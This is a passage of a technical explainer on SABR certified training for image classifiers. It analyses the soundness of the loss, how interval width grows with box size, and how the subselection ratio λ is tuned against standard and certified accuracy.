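With several wrong classes, even a sound upper bound on the loss does not prove robustness. Suppose there are two wrong classes, and the loss over the ball peaks at an input where both logit differences (wrong class minus correct class) are −0.1. The loss there is 1.03. At another input in the ball, the differences are 0.1 and −3, so the network misclassifies it, but the loss is only 0.77 because the second difference contributes almost nothing. A very small box around the first input gives a loss at least as high as any in the ball, yet its bounds on both differences are about −0.1, so the network appears robust. To bound every logit difference soundly, a box would have to contain a worst point for each wrong class, but SABR uses one box for all of them.

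With more than two classes, there is also looseness that does not come from the interval rules. Suppose the two logit differences are x and −x, for x between −1 and 1. Each has an exact maximum of 1, and putting both maxima into the cross-entropy formula gives 1.86. The true worst-case loss is 1.41, because when one difference is 1 the other is −1.

Shrinking the outputs of unstable ReLUs can also make the lower inequality fail, because the shrunken interval may leave out the neuron's value at the attacked point. In Example B with λ = 0.55, the small box runs from −0.1 to 1 and both ReLUs are unstable. The bound is −0.3 without shrinking. With shrinking it is 0.8 · (1 + 0.2) − 1.5 = −0.54, which is below the −0.5 that the attack reached. The resulting loss is 0.459, lower than the 0.474 at x*.

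The upper inequality still holds, because the shrunken intervals lie inside the ordinary ones. But the loss no longer always increases with λ. As λ passes 0.5, the bound in Example B drops from −0.5 to −0.7, because ReLU(x) becomes unstable and its output shrinks by a fifth. Setting λ = 1 also no longer guarantees a sound bound.

### Comparison with exact solutions

Müller and colleagues measured how far the SABR bound lies from the true worst case. The exact worst case is practical to compute only for small networks, so they trained one with two convolutional layers and one linear layer on MNIST at ε = 0.1, once with IBP and once with SABR at λ = 0.1. They computed the exact worst case over the ball for the first 100 test images using mixed integer linear programming, which represents each ReLU that could be either on or off by a yes-or-no variable and searches all combinations that could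 matter.

The quantity compared is the largest logit difference over all wrong classes. Müller and colleagues computed three approximations of it for each image:

- PGD with 50 steps and three restarts for each wrong class
- the SABR bound, from the same eight-step attack as in training
- the IBP bound on the whole ball.

They then plotted histograms of each approximation minus the exact value. An attack never overestimates the exact value and IBP never underestimates it, but SABR can do either.

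The IBP bounds were relatively loose, especially on the SABR-trained network. The SABR bounds had a smaller average absolute error than IBP or PGD, but they were clearly unsound, often falling below the true worst case. A weak PGD baseline does not explain SABR's smaller error, because PGD used 27 runs of 50 steps per image, a much stronger attack than the one inside SABR.

This supports the claim that a small box gives a closer estimate than a point or the full ball, but the evidence is limited. The test used only 100 images and a three-layer network, whereas CNN7 has seven layers and far more neurons, and interval errors accumulate with depth. The box was also smaller than in the published MNIST recipe, which uses λ = 0.4 at this ε. Müller and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on CIFAR-10, where computing exact solutions for a full-size network would take far too long.

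The histograms also show only the total error, so an estimate close to the exact value may have little looseness and little omission, or a good deal of both that nearly cancel, as at λ = 0.75 in Example B. Agreement on the largest logit difference also does not determine the loss. Müller and colleagues show that when the largest bound is positive, the cross-entropy lies between that bound and that bound plus ln(n), where n is the number of classes. For ten classes, this is a range of about 2.3.

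### Where the guarantee comes from

An unsound training loss cannot produce a false certificate, because the certificate does not use the loss. Mao and colleagues prove that a continuous classifier is robust over the ball, with the true class as the sole winner, exactly when the maximum over the ball of each other class's logit minus the true class's logit is below zero. MN-BAB tries to prove this condition after training, and the condition contains neither λ nor the attacked point.

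In Example B with λ = 0.5, the network is not robust even though the training bound is −0.5, because that bound does not cover the full interval from −1 to 1. A verifier checks the full interval and splits it according to which ReLU is on. For positive x, d equals x − 1.5 and is at most −0.5. For negative x, d equals −2x − 1.5, which reaches 0.5 at x = −1. The network misclassifies that input, so the image does not count towards certified accuracy.

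Even sound training bounds would not replace verification after training, because each weight update changes the network they were computed for. Researchers therefore verify IBP-trained networks too.

The unsound loss can leave the network non-robust, or robust but hard to certify, on some images. One SABR network that Müller and colleagues checked on the full CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 classified 79.52% of the images correctly. Attacks failed on 65.76%, and MN-BAB certified 62.57%, leaving 319 images on which the attacks failed but MN-BAB could not prove robustness. The size of this gap depends on λ.

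### Whether a closer loss trains better

Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's success partly to its small, well-placed box, which they say often gives a good proxy for the worst-case loss over the whole ball. They add that the interval rules keep the loss easy to optimise. Mao and colleagues likewise describe SABR as unsound but generally more precise than IBP.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) propose a different explanation in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. They hypothesise that the key property is expressivity, the ability of a loss to span the range between lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss. In SABR without shrinking, the over-approximation coefficient λ sets the position in that range.

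To test the hypothesis, De Palma and colleagues built losses from convex combinations of adversarial attacks and IBP bounds, making them expressive by construction and otherwise as simple as possible. MTL-IBP, for example, uses the loss (1 − α) · L_att + α · L_IBP, with α between 0 and 1. It has no small box and does not model what happens between the attacked point and the full ball. These losses nevertheless gave state-of-the-art results in a variety of settings.

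They then examined how the coefficient relates to standard and certified accuracy across several expressive losses. They concluded that expressivity is essential, but that approximating the worst-case loss more closely does not necessarily improve the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

Example B shows one way this can happen. We treat the 1 in front of ReLU(x) and the 2 in front of ReLU(−x) as trainable output weights, and compare three losses that all equal 0.974 on this image when the attack ends at x = 1.

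| Loss | Gradient for the weight of ReLU(x) | Gradient for the weight of ReLU(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0 | 0.62 |
| SABR, λ = 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| MTL-IBP, α ≈ 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Only the second weight makes the network fail, and the true worst-case loss updates only that weight. SABR and MTL-IBP match its value but push harder on the first weight, which already does no harm. A loss can therefore equal the worst-case loss and still train the network differently. SABR and MTL-IBP give similar updates here by different methods, which may partly explain why simple mixtures like MTL-IBP can compete with SABR. This illustration uses one input, and De Palma and colleagues do not base their conclusion on it.

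Tighter bounds on the box need not bring the loss closer to the worst case over the ball. In Example B at λ = 0.75, enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, as CROWN does, gives a bound of exactly −0.5 on d. This removes all the looseness but leaves the omission error of −1, so the estimate goes from exactly right to 1 too low. In the ablation by Müller and colleagues, the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds lowered certified accuracy. That result does not settle whether a loss closer to the worst case helps, because without exact values for the ablation networks we cannot tell whether CROWN-IBP made the estimate better or worse.

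The same ablation does show that a very poor estimate trains badly, since centring the boxes on the original image or at random places reduced certified accuracy by more than half. This is compatible with the conclusion of De Palma and colleagues, who argue only that a closer estimate of the worst-case loss does not necessarily train a better network.

Researchers have to choose λ by comparing the accuracies of networks trained with different values. Choosing the λ that brings the SABR loss closest to the exact worst-case loss on a few images need not give the best network, on the SABR paper's evidence.

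## How interval width grows with the size of the box

Networks trained with SABR at a small λ keep more standard accuracy than those trained with IBP. Müller and colleagues attribute this to narrower output intervals, since wide intervals increase the loss and so constrain the weights. They argue that the output intervals narrow faster than the box shrinks, so a box a tenth as wide imposes much less than a tenth of the restriction on the network. They analyze the loss first, then the linear layers, then the ReLUs.

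### Centre and radius in the loss

For each wrong class i, IBP returns an interval for the logit difference dᵢ, with a centre cᵢ and a radius rᵢ. Its upper end goes into the cross-entropy formula:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(cᵢ + rᵢ)).

Let M be the largest cᵢ + rᵢ over the wrong classes, and n the number of classes. The sum contains exp(M), so L is larger than M. If M is positive, the 1 and the n − 1 exponentials are all at most exp(M), and together they stay below n · exp(M). Hence

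M < L < M + ln(n).

When M is large, lowering it lowers the loss by nearly the same amount. This approximation is less accurate on TinyImageNet, where ln(n) is 5.3, than on CIFAR-10, where it is 2.3. Müller and colleagues use the approximation for images with positive M, which they say account for most of the total loss.

The upper limit, M + ln(2), fails when M is clearly negative. At the original input of Example A, M is −2.5 and the loss is 0.079, which is above the limit of −1.81. In this range the loss grows roughly exponentially with M. With two classes, it rises sevenfold, from 0.018 to 0.127, as M goes from −4 to −2.

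Müller and colleagues call the centre the accuracy term and the radius the robustness term. The centre is roughly the logit difference at x′, the middle of the small box, and the radius accounts for the rest of the box. Linear layers map the centre of a box exactly to the centre of the output box. An unstable ReLU whose input interval has centre c and radius r produces an output interval whose centre is (r − |c|)/2 above ReLU(c).

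In Example A, with the attacked point at (1, 1), the two terms are as follows.

| λ | Centre of the interval for d | Radius | Upper bound on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Going from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.1 lowers the radius by 1.2 but raises the centre by 0.4, because the middle of the box moves closer to the attacked corner. The smaller box thus shifts the loss from the robustness term towards the accuracy term, which gives accuracy more weight in training. Müller and colleagues expect the two terms to conflict, since a locally robust network must be insensitive to fine-grained image patterns that help distinguish the classes.

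### Linear layers multiply the radius

If every input to a linear layer has the same radius, each neuron's output radius is that radius times the neuron's row norm, the sum of the absolute weights in its row of the weight matrix. This factor does not depend on the size of the box. The neuron x₁ − x₂ in Example A has a row norm of 2, so its output radius is twice the input radius.

Müller and colleagues measured the average row norm in each layer of three CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 2/255. They merged each batch normalisation layer with the layer before it.

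| Layer | PGD | SABR | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.88 | 3.21 | 2.54 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.29 | 4.19 | 17.81 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.86 | 4.48 | 6.60 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.47 | 5.62 | 31.77 |
| Linear 1 | 30.60 | 19.52 | 32.25 |
| Linear 2 | 40.07 | 34.32 | 97.20 |

They write that most linear and convolutional layers have factors between 10 and 100. This is true of the PGD network, where six of the seven averages lie in that range. Four averages do in the IBP network, and only those of the two linear layers do in the SABR network. All five convolutions of the SABR network have averages below 6, and the first one makes the box narrower. Training on intervals mainly reduces the factors in the early layers. In the last layer, the average of the IBP network is more than twice that of the PGD network.

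Multiplying the seven averages gives about 350 million for the PGD network, 19 million for the IBP network and 170,000 for the SABR network. These products are a poor guide to the width of the output. By this measure, the IBP network would be about 100 times looser than the SABR network, yet the IBP network's loss on the full ball is much lower. A likely reason is that a row norm counts every input equally. A ReLU that stays off outputs an interval of radius zero, so its weights in the next layer add nothing to the width, and about three quarters of the ReLUs in the IBP network are off at a typical input.

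Interval width can grow exponentially with depth even if the network does not stretch its inputs. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, analysed a chain of random orthogonal layers, which preserve distances by rotating or reflecting their inputs. With n neurons per layer, IBP multiplies the width by about √(2n/π) in every layer, while the smallest box around the true outputs grows by that factor only once. For n = 512 the factor is about 18, so after two layers the IBP intervals are about 326 times as wide as the input box, although a box about 18 times as wide would contain the true outputs.

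This growth with depth does not by itself make the output intervals of small boxes disproportionately narrow. In the purely linear networks that Mao and colleagues analyse, the IBP radius is proportional to the radius of the input box, so a box with λ = 0.1 gives output intervals a tenth as wide as the full ball at any depth. The gradient of the radius with respect to the weights and the excess of the IBP radius over the exact one also fall to a tenth. A recent paper, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explains SABR by the smaller approximation error of a small box and notes that this error grows with depth. A proportional reduction is enough for that explanation. Müller and colleagues claim a more than proportional reduction, which only the ReLUs can provide.

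### ReLU layers and the growth theorem

The earlier paper *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the interval centres entering a ReLU layer are spread symmetrically around zero. Under this assumption, the layer halves the average interval width for boxes of any size.

They used this to study networks before training, where the assumption holds. In that case, a linear layer followed by ReLUs multiplies the width by half the row norm. With Xavier initialisation, a common way of drawing the starting weights, this factor is √n/4 for a layer with n inputs per neuron, which is 45 for the largest layer in their experiments. They instead drew starting weights with an expected row norm of 2, so that the width stays constant from layer to layer. SABR later adopted this initialisation.

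After training, more ReLUs are off than on, so the centres are no longer distributed symmetrically around zero. Shi and colleagues observed that IBP training contributes to this, because a neuron that is always off has no interval error. Müller and colleagues therefore derive how interval width grows when centres are more often negative than positive.

Take a ReLU whose input interval has centre c and radius δ. Its output radius is

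- 0 if c ≤ −δ, because the neuron is off throughout
- (c + δ)/2 if c lies between −δ and δ, because the output runs from 0 to c + δ
- δ if c ≥ δ, because the neuron is on throughout.

If δ increases slightly, the output radius grows at a rate of 0, ½ or 1 in these cases. Averaged over the neurons in a layer, the rate is

½ · P(−δ < c < δ) + P(c > δ).

As δ increases further, neurons with c near −δ switch from off to unstable, and each raises the rate by ½. Neurons with c near δ switch from on to unstable, and each lowers it by ½. If p is the density of the centres, the slope of the rate is therefore

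½ · (p(−δ) − p(δ)).

If p(−z) is larger than p(z) for every positive z, this slope is positive and the curve of average output radius against δ bends upwards. Müller and colleagues state in their theorem that the curve lies above each of its tangents to the right of the point of contact. Since the curve starts at zero, multiplying the width of the input interval by a λ between 0 and 1 multiplies the average output radius by less than λ.

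For a worked case, let the centres have density 0.75 between −1 and 0 and density 0.25 between 0 and 1, so that three quarters of the neurons are off at the centre of their interval. For δ up to 1, the three groups contribute as follows:

- neurons that are on throughout: 0.25 · (1 − δ) · δ
- unstable neurons with positive centres: 0.1875δ²
- unstable neurons with negative centres: 0.1875δ².

The sum is 0.125δ² + 0.25δ.

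| Input radius δ | Always on | Unstable | Average output radius | Output radius divided by δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% | 0.156 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | 22.5% | 10% | 0.02625 | 0.263 |

Shrinking δ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the average output radius 14.3-fold, from 0.375 to 0.02625, whereas a linear layer would cut it tenfold. With equal densities on both sides, the squared term vanishes and the average output radius is half the input radius, as in the analysis by Shi and colleagues.

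The extra reduction from one layer is limited. For very small boxes, the output radius divided by δ approaches the share of neurons that are on at the centre, here 0.25. This ratio cannot exceed ½ while negative centres are more common than positive ones. In this example, shrinking the box from δ = 1 gains at most a factor of 1.5 over a proportional reduction.

The effect can compound over several layers. Suppose that the interval centres at each of six ReLU layers have the distribution from the example, and that a linear layer after each ReLU layer multiplies the radius by 8/3. An interval of radius 1 keeps its radius through all six pairs of layers. An interval of radius 0.1 shrinks to 0.07 after the first pair, 0.048 after the second and 0.010 after the sixth. A tenfold smaller box thus gives an output interval about 99 times narrower.

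The theorem holds only for a single ReLU layer, on average over the centres, and with the same centres at every box size. To extend it to a stack of layers, Müller and colleagues multiply the growth rates of all layers and infer that total growth is exponential in depth and super-linear in the input radius. But in a real network, unstable ReLUs shift the centres that enter the next layer by an amount that depends on the box, and SABR also moves the centre of the input box when λ changes.

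The condition on the centres can also fail. A network with more negative than positive centres overall may still have more positive ones at some distance from zero. In Example A, neither hidden neuron has a negative centre, and when λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the box shrinks tenfold but the radius of the interval for d shrinks only 6.7-fold, from 2 to 0.3.

### Loss curves over box size

To check the account on full networks, Müller and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks, trained with SABR at λ = 0.05, IBP and PGD. For each network, they plotted the average cross-entropy computed from the interval bounds against the size of the box. They centred the boxes on the original images, so only the size changed.

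On the full ball, the SABR network has a much higher loss than the IBP network, but SABR training never uses that loss. At the box sizes used in training, 0.05 for SABR and 1 for IBP, the SABR network has a much lower loss. The gap between this loss and the ordinary loss on clean images is also smaller for SABR, and Müller and colleagues interpret this gap as the strength of the regularisation. DeepPoly bounds considerably lower the SABR network's loss on large boxes but do not help the IBP network, whose interval bounds are already nearly as good.

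The loss of both the SABR and the IBP network grows faster than linearly with the size of the box. Müller and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, over a wide range of sizes in the IBP network. The loss of the PGD network grows only slightly faster than linearly, which they attribute to its many unstable ReLUs, especially in later layers. When most neurons in a layer are unstable, the layer roughly halves the radius whatever the size of the box, so the growth is close to linear.

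Centring the boxes on attacked points changes the loss little compared with the choice of training method, so the curves around clean images are a fair guide to the effect of box size where SABR puts its boxes.

The growth theorem does not explain well why the IBP and SABR curves are so steep. Its growth rate depends only on the share of ReLUs that are always on and half the share that are unstable. Müller and colleagues report both shares, averaged over layers and test images, and the rates below follow from those averages.

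| Network | Growth rate for a very small box | Growth rate for the full ball |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| SABR | 0.359 | 0.361 |
| PGD | 0.365 | 0.480 |

In the IBP and SABR networks the rate hardly changes, so an average ReLU layer multiplies the interval width by an almost constant factor. On these figures, the output width should be nearly proportional to the size of the box. The rate rises only in the PGD network, yet that network's loss curve is the closest to a straight line. Mao and colleagues similarly treat trained ReLU networks as locally linear, because only about 1% of neurons are unstable at the usual perturbation sizes.

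The cross-entropy may be one reason for the steep curves. When M is negative, the loss is roughly an exponential of M, so it can rise exponentially while the interval width grows only in proportion to the box. M is negative for images that the network classifies with a margin even under interval bounds, which should be common in the IBP and SABR networks at small box sizes. The PGD network's intervals are so wide that M is probably positive for most box sizes, where the loss grows roughly linearly with the width. The PGD network's slightly super-linear curve is consistent with the modest rise in its growth rate from 0.365 to 0.480.

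The averages over layers may also hide a stronger effect. Intervals are widest in the last layers, where a few newly unstable neurons could have a disproportionately large effect. Plotting the radius of the logit differences against λ, layer by layer, would separate these explanations, but the published curves show only the loss.

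## Choosing the size of the box

A smaller box constrains the network less, which helps accuracy, but a network trained on very small boxes is hard to certify. The subselection ratio λ sets this balance. Müller and colleagues publish one value of λ for each benchmark. For pixels that are not close to black or white, the box radius is τ = λε.

| Benchmark | λ | Box radius λε | Largest shift of the centre, (1 − λ)ε |
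|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.2/255 | 1.8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 | 2.4/255 |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.4/255 | 0.6/255 |

On CIFAR-10, the box radius is 28 times larger at ε = 8/255 than at 2/255, because ε is four times larger and λ is seven times larger. The small box at 8/255 is 2.8 times as wide as the entire perturbation ball at 2/255. The attack can also move the centre of the box by at most 30% of ε at 8/255, compared with 90% at 2/255, so training at 8/255 is much closer to IBP training.

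Each λ stays fixed throughout training, even while ε rises during warm-up.

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger ε is paired with the larger λ. Mao and colleagues observe that on these datasets IBP does well at large perturbation sizes and other methods improve on it only a little. They infer that stronger regularisation is crucial for certifiability at these sizes. The pattern does not hold across datasets. TinyImageNet's ε is half the smaller CIFAR-10 ε, but its published λ is four times as large.

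λ also determines the size of the box only in combination with the radius used in training, which can differ from the radius used in testing. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues keep λ at 0.4 but train with a radius of 0.2. The box radius is then 0.08, twice the original value.

### Accuracy across the range of λ

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with values of λ from 0.0125 to 1 to see how λ affects accuracy. They certified each network on the first 1,000 test images with three increasingly precise verifiers: interval bounds, DeepPoly and MN-BAB. They also attacked each network with 50 PGD steps and five random restarts.

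Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose as λ fell. The certified accuracies depended on the verifier:

- **Interval bounds:** certified accuracy fell quickly as λ decreased, although these are the bounds that SABR trains on.
- **DeepPoly:** certified accuracy fell more slowly, but it did not benefit from the more accurate networks.
- **MN-BAB:** certified accuracy first rose and then fell, so the best λ lay between the two ends of the range.

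At λ = 1, which is IBP training, the three verifiers gave nearly the same result. For a published IBP network on the full CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, interval bounds certify 34.97% of images and MN-BAB certifies 35.30%. Attacks fail on 35.43%, so a perfect verifier could certify at most 0.13 points more than MN-BAB.

The choice of verifier matters much more when λ is small. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the published SABR recipes in their own code and certified the networks with CROWN, which is equivalent to DeepPoly. For 2/255, where λ is 0.1, CROWN certified 46.29% of images, while the original paper reports 62.84% with MN-BAB. For 8/255, where λ is 0.7, the corresponding figures were 34.47% and 35.13%. The networks are not identical, but the difference between a 16.6-point gap and a 0.7-point gap is far larger than the variation between training runs.

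The sweep is too coarse to locate the best λ precisely. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy near 61% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparing networks on the same images reduces this noise but does not remove it. The sweep also leaves out ReLU shrinking, which the published recipe for 2/255 uses to weaken the constraint further.

### Why the best value depends on the verifier

Example A shows why a more precise verifier allows a smaller box. Replace the constant 2.5 in that network with an adjustable number b:

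d(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − b.

If the attack ends anywhere on the edge x₁ = 1, the SABR bound on d is 2 + 2λ − b. Suppose training changes only b, raising it until this bound reaches zero at b = 2 + 2λ. A verifier then has to bound d over the whole ball. Interval bounds give 4 − b, and straight-line bounds such as CROWN give 3 − b. MN-BAB finds the true maximum, 2 − b, by splitting cases.

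| λ in training | Resulting b | Interval bound | CROWN bound | MN-BAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A negative bound proves robustness, and a bound of zero becomes negative if b increases slightly. Interval bounds can therefore prove robustness only when λ = 1, CROWN when λ is at least 0.5, and MN-BAB for every λ in the table.

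A larger b makes certification easier but lowers accuracy. The network correctly classifies an image of the other class at (x₁, 0), with x₁ positive, only if 2x₁ − b is positive, so x₁ must exceed b/2. This threshold is 2 after training with λ = 1 and 1.1 after training with λ = 0.1. The first network therefore misclassifies images with x₁ between 1.1 and 2 that the second classifies correctly, and its larger b has no benefit if MN-BAB does the verification.

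The example does not reproduce the fall in MN-BAB's certified accuracy at very small λ, because the verifier has only a few cases to check in a network with two neurons. In CNN7, a weaker constraint leaves more unstable ReLUs to split on, so the verifier runs out of time on more images. This fits the sweep, where accuracy under attack kept rising as λ fell. The networks were apparently still robust on those images, at least against that attack, but MN-BAB could no longer prove it.

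The effect of box size also depends on the network's width. Müller and colleagues repeated the sweep on a narrower CNN7 with half as many filters in each convolutional layer and 216 instead of 512 neurons in the fully connected layer. They found the same trends, but stronger, and attributed this to narrow networks being easier to over-regularise. A large box thus reduces a narrow network's accuracy more, so a λ chosen for the standard CNN7 may not suit a narrower one.

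Wider networks may be slower to verify. In the experiments of Kaulen and colleagues, with a limit of 300 seconds per image, verifying SABR networks took an average of 14 seconds per image for the narrow CNN7 and 21 for the wide one. The networks also differed in their training settings, so width may not explain the whole difference.

### Why no formula gives λ

The theory of interval growth describes how a fixed network's output intervals widen as the box grows. Changing λ changes the weights that training finds, and the theory does not predict those weights. Certified accuracy also depends on how many images the verifier can decide before its time limit, which nobody can calculate from λ and ε.

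Several other settings affect the same balance. A larger training radius, a stronger ℓ1 penalty or a wider attack can make up for a smaller box, while ReLU shrinking acts in the same direction as making the box smaller. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained for 2/255 used λ = 0.012, but one reached 60.03% certified accuracy and the other 64.11%. The second used a larger training radius, and its learning rate and several other settings also differed.

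Researchers therefore train networks with different values of λ and compare them. The best value depends on the objective, since a smaller λ can raise standard accuracy while lowering certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues aim for the highest certified accuracy and treat gains in standard accuracy as a bonus. De Palma and colleagues maximised the sum of the two accuracies when they tuned their losses.

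### Tuning in practice and its cost

Müller and colleagues do not say how they chose their values of λ or which images they used to do so. They report final results on the test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on the validation set of TinyImageNet, whose test labels are unavailable. Their sweep over λ also uses test images.

Mao and colleagues start from published values of λ. If there is a large gap between the robustness estimated with attacks and the robustness the verifier can prove, they raise λ in steps of 0.1 until performance no longer improves consistently. This procedure only raises λ, so it cannot correct a published value that is too large. They did plot the trade-off for a range of λ on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As in the original sweep, reducing λ at first improved both standard and certified accuracy, but past a certain point it severely reduced certified accuracy.

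Training a CIFAR-10 network takes about 7 hours and verifying it with MN-BAB takes about 28, so testing ten values of λ on the full test set would take about 350 hours, or two weeks on a single card. Certifying only 1,000 images would cut this to roughly 100 hours if verification time falls in proportion, but the comparison would be noisier.

A cheaper verifier reduces the cost but, judging by the sweep, would favour too large a λ.

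### Searching for several trade-offs at once

Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single configurations is misleading, because each one reflects a particular trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. They instead search for a Pareto front, the set of configurations for which no other configuration found is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

Their search is a form of Bayesian optimisation. It first trains networks with ten random configurations and fits a statistical model to each of the two accuracies. It then repeatedly selects the configuration predicted to extend the front most, trains a network with it and updates the models. Each run has 100 trials, and they combine the fronts of three runs with different random seeds. To avoid wasting trials on extreme trade-offs, they set minimum accuracies, which for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 are 60% standard and 40%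 certified.

For SABR, Kaulen and colleagues' search varies λ together with the training radius, the number and size of attack steps, the learning rate, the warm-up length and other settings. It can enlarge the training radius by a factor of up to 2 and the attack radius by a factor of up to 3. They let the search enlarge the attack radius because this puts more weight on the adversarial part of the loss, much as ReLU shrinking does.

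During the search, they estimate certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, using the slower methods only on images that the faster ones fail to certify. They then run αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, only on the networks on the resulting front, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. If the front has more than five networks, they group those with nearly identical accuracies and verify one from each group.

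This makes a large search feasible. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the 300 trials took about 227 hours on Nvidia H100 cards, or 45 minutes per trial. Verifying the 11 networks from the front took another 1,590 hours, about 145 hours per network. At that rate, complete verification of all 300 configurations would have taken almost five years on one card. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 cut verification time to about a seventh and gave nearly the same front.

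However, the estimates from incomplete verifiers don't always rank networks the way complete verification does. Kaulen and colleagues compared the two rankings for the SABR networks on each front. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.84 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.67 at 2/255 and 0.39 on TinyImageNet, where they compared only seven networks. The comparison excludes configurations that the incomplete verifiers ruled out, so the search may have missed networks that only a complete verifier could certify.

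### What the search found for SABR

Kaulen and colleagues used fANOVA to estimate how much of the variation in predicted accuracy each setting explains. λ was among the most important settings for SABR on every benchmark they examined, and it controlled the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy very effectively. The attack settings and the training radius also had a strong influence.

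Three SABR configurations are published for each benchmark, two from the ends of the front and one from the middle. The table gives their settings, with the box radius calculated as λ times the training radius.

| Benchmark | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | λ | Training radius factor | Attack radius factor | Box radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.10% | 60.03% | 0.012 | 1.14 | 2.64 | 0.027/255 |
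| | 81.96% | 64.11% | 0.012 | 1.55 | 2.85 | 0.037/255 |
| | 79.90% | 64.49% | 0.029 | 1.53 | 2.93 | 0.089/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 59.12% | 28.68% | 0.305 | 1.46 | 2.71 | 3.6/255 |
| | 58.12% | 31.55% | 0.336 | 1.48 | 2.74 | 4.0/255 |
| | 54.93% | 34.96% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.35 | 4.0/255 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 42.27% | 23.13% | 0.001 | 1.46 | 1.78 | 0.0015/255 |
| | 42.10% | 27.42% | 0.001 | 1.27 | 2.29 | 0.0013/255 |
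| | 40.61% | 28.86% | 0.002 | 1.78 | 2.72 | 0.0036/255 |

On all three benchmarks, the configuration with the highest certified accuracy also has the largest λ. The best λ can depend on the objective. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, λ = 0.029 gives the highest certified accuracy in this table, while λ = 0.012 gives the highest sum of the two accuracies.

The boxes at 2/255 are two to seven times smaller than the published one. A λ of 0.012 is at the bottom of the range that Müller and colleagues tested, where MN-BAB's certified accuracy had fallen from its peak. The new networks still certify more images than the original SABR network if the training radius is large enough, as in the second and third rows. The wider attack and larger training radius probably restore some of the constraint lost by shrinking the box.

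The change is largest on TinyImageNet. The published λ of 0.4 is at least 200 times the values in the table, and the original network reached only 28.85% standard and 20.46% certified accuracy. The new values are so small that training is close to adversarial training on an enlarged region. This is strong evidence that the published recipe was poorly tuned for this dataset, but the search changed many settings at once, so it doesn't show that λ alone was responsible for the poor results.

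These networks also took much longer to verify. On TinyImageNet, αβ-CROWN needed about 127 hours per network, while Müller and colleagues report about two hours for theirs with MN-BAB. A smaller λ would leave more work for the verifier, but the two figures come from different verifiers and hardware.

The limits of the search range for λ, 0.001 and 0.5, affect two of the three benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues write that their search space includes all values from earlier work, but it excludes the published 0.6 for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 0.7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the CIFAR-10 setting, the network with the highest certified accuracy has λ = 0.5, the upper limit, and certifies slightly fewer images than the original SABR network (34.96% against 35.13%). The search could have enlarged the box by raising the training radius, but it did not in this configuration. A larger λ might have done better.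 On TinyImageNet, λ is at or near the lower limit, so even smaller values might have worked.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement a search over λ alone would have found. Kaulen and colleagues made this kind of comparison only for MTL-IBP, varying its mixing coefficient α over 20 values and keeping the other published settings. The joint search matched the resulting front at 8/255 and beat it in places at 2/255.

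### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues describe tuning on the test set as common practice in certified training, citing the work of Mao and colleagues as an example. They do the same in their main experiments so that their results are comparable. This practice inflates reported accuracies, because the configuration that scores highest on a set of images does so partly by chance. Reporting only the best of several runs inflates them further. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three random seeds and reported the best result, whereas they use one fixed seed throughout.

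To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on validation images were worse than the corresponding fronts tuned on the test set in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated how well certified training generalises.

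Some of the difference may come from training on fewer images. Holding out a fifth of them would lower accuracy even if the tuning were equally good. Unless the final networks were retrained on all the images, the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Random variation between training runs also limits how finely λ can be tuned. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their chosen configurations with three seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and some networks were no longer on the front. They therefore count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points. The last two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, trained with λ = 0.012 and λ = 0.029, differ by 0.38 points in certified accuracy, which by this standard is too little to show which value is better for certification.

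## What training on small boxes does to the network

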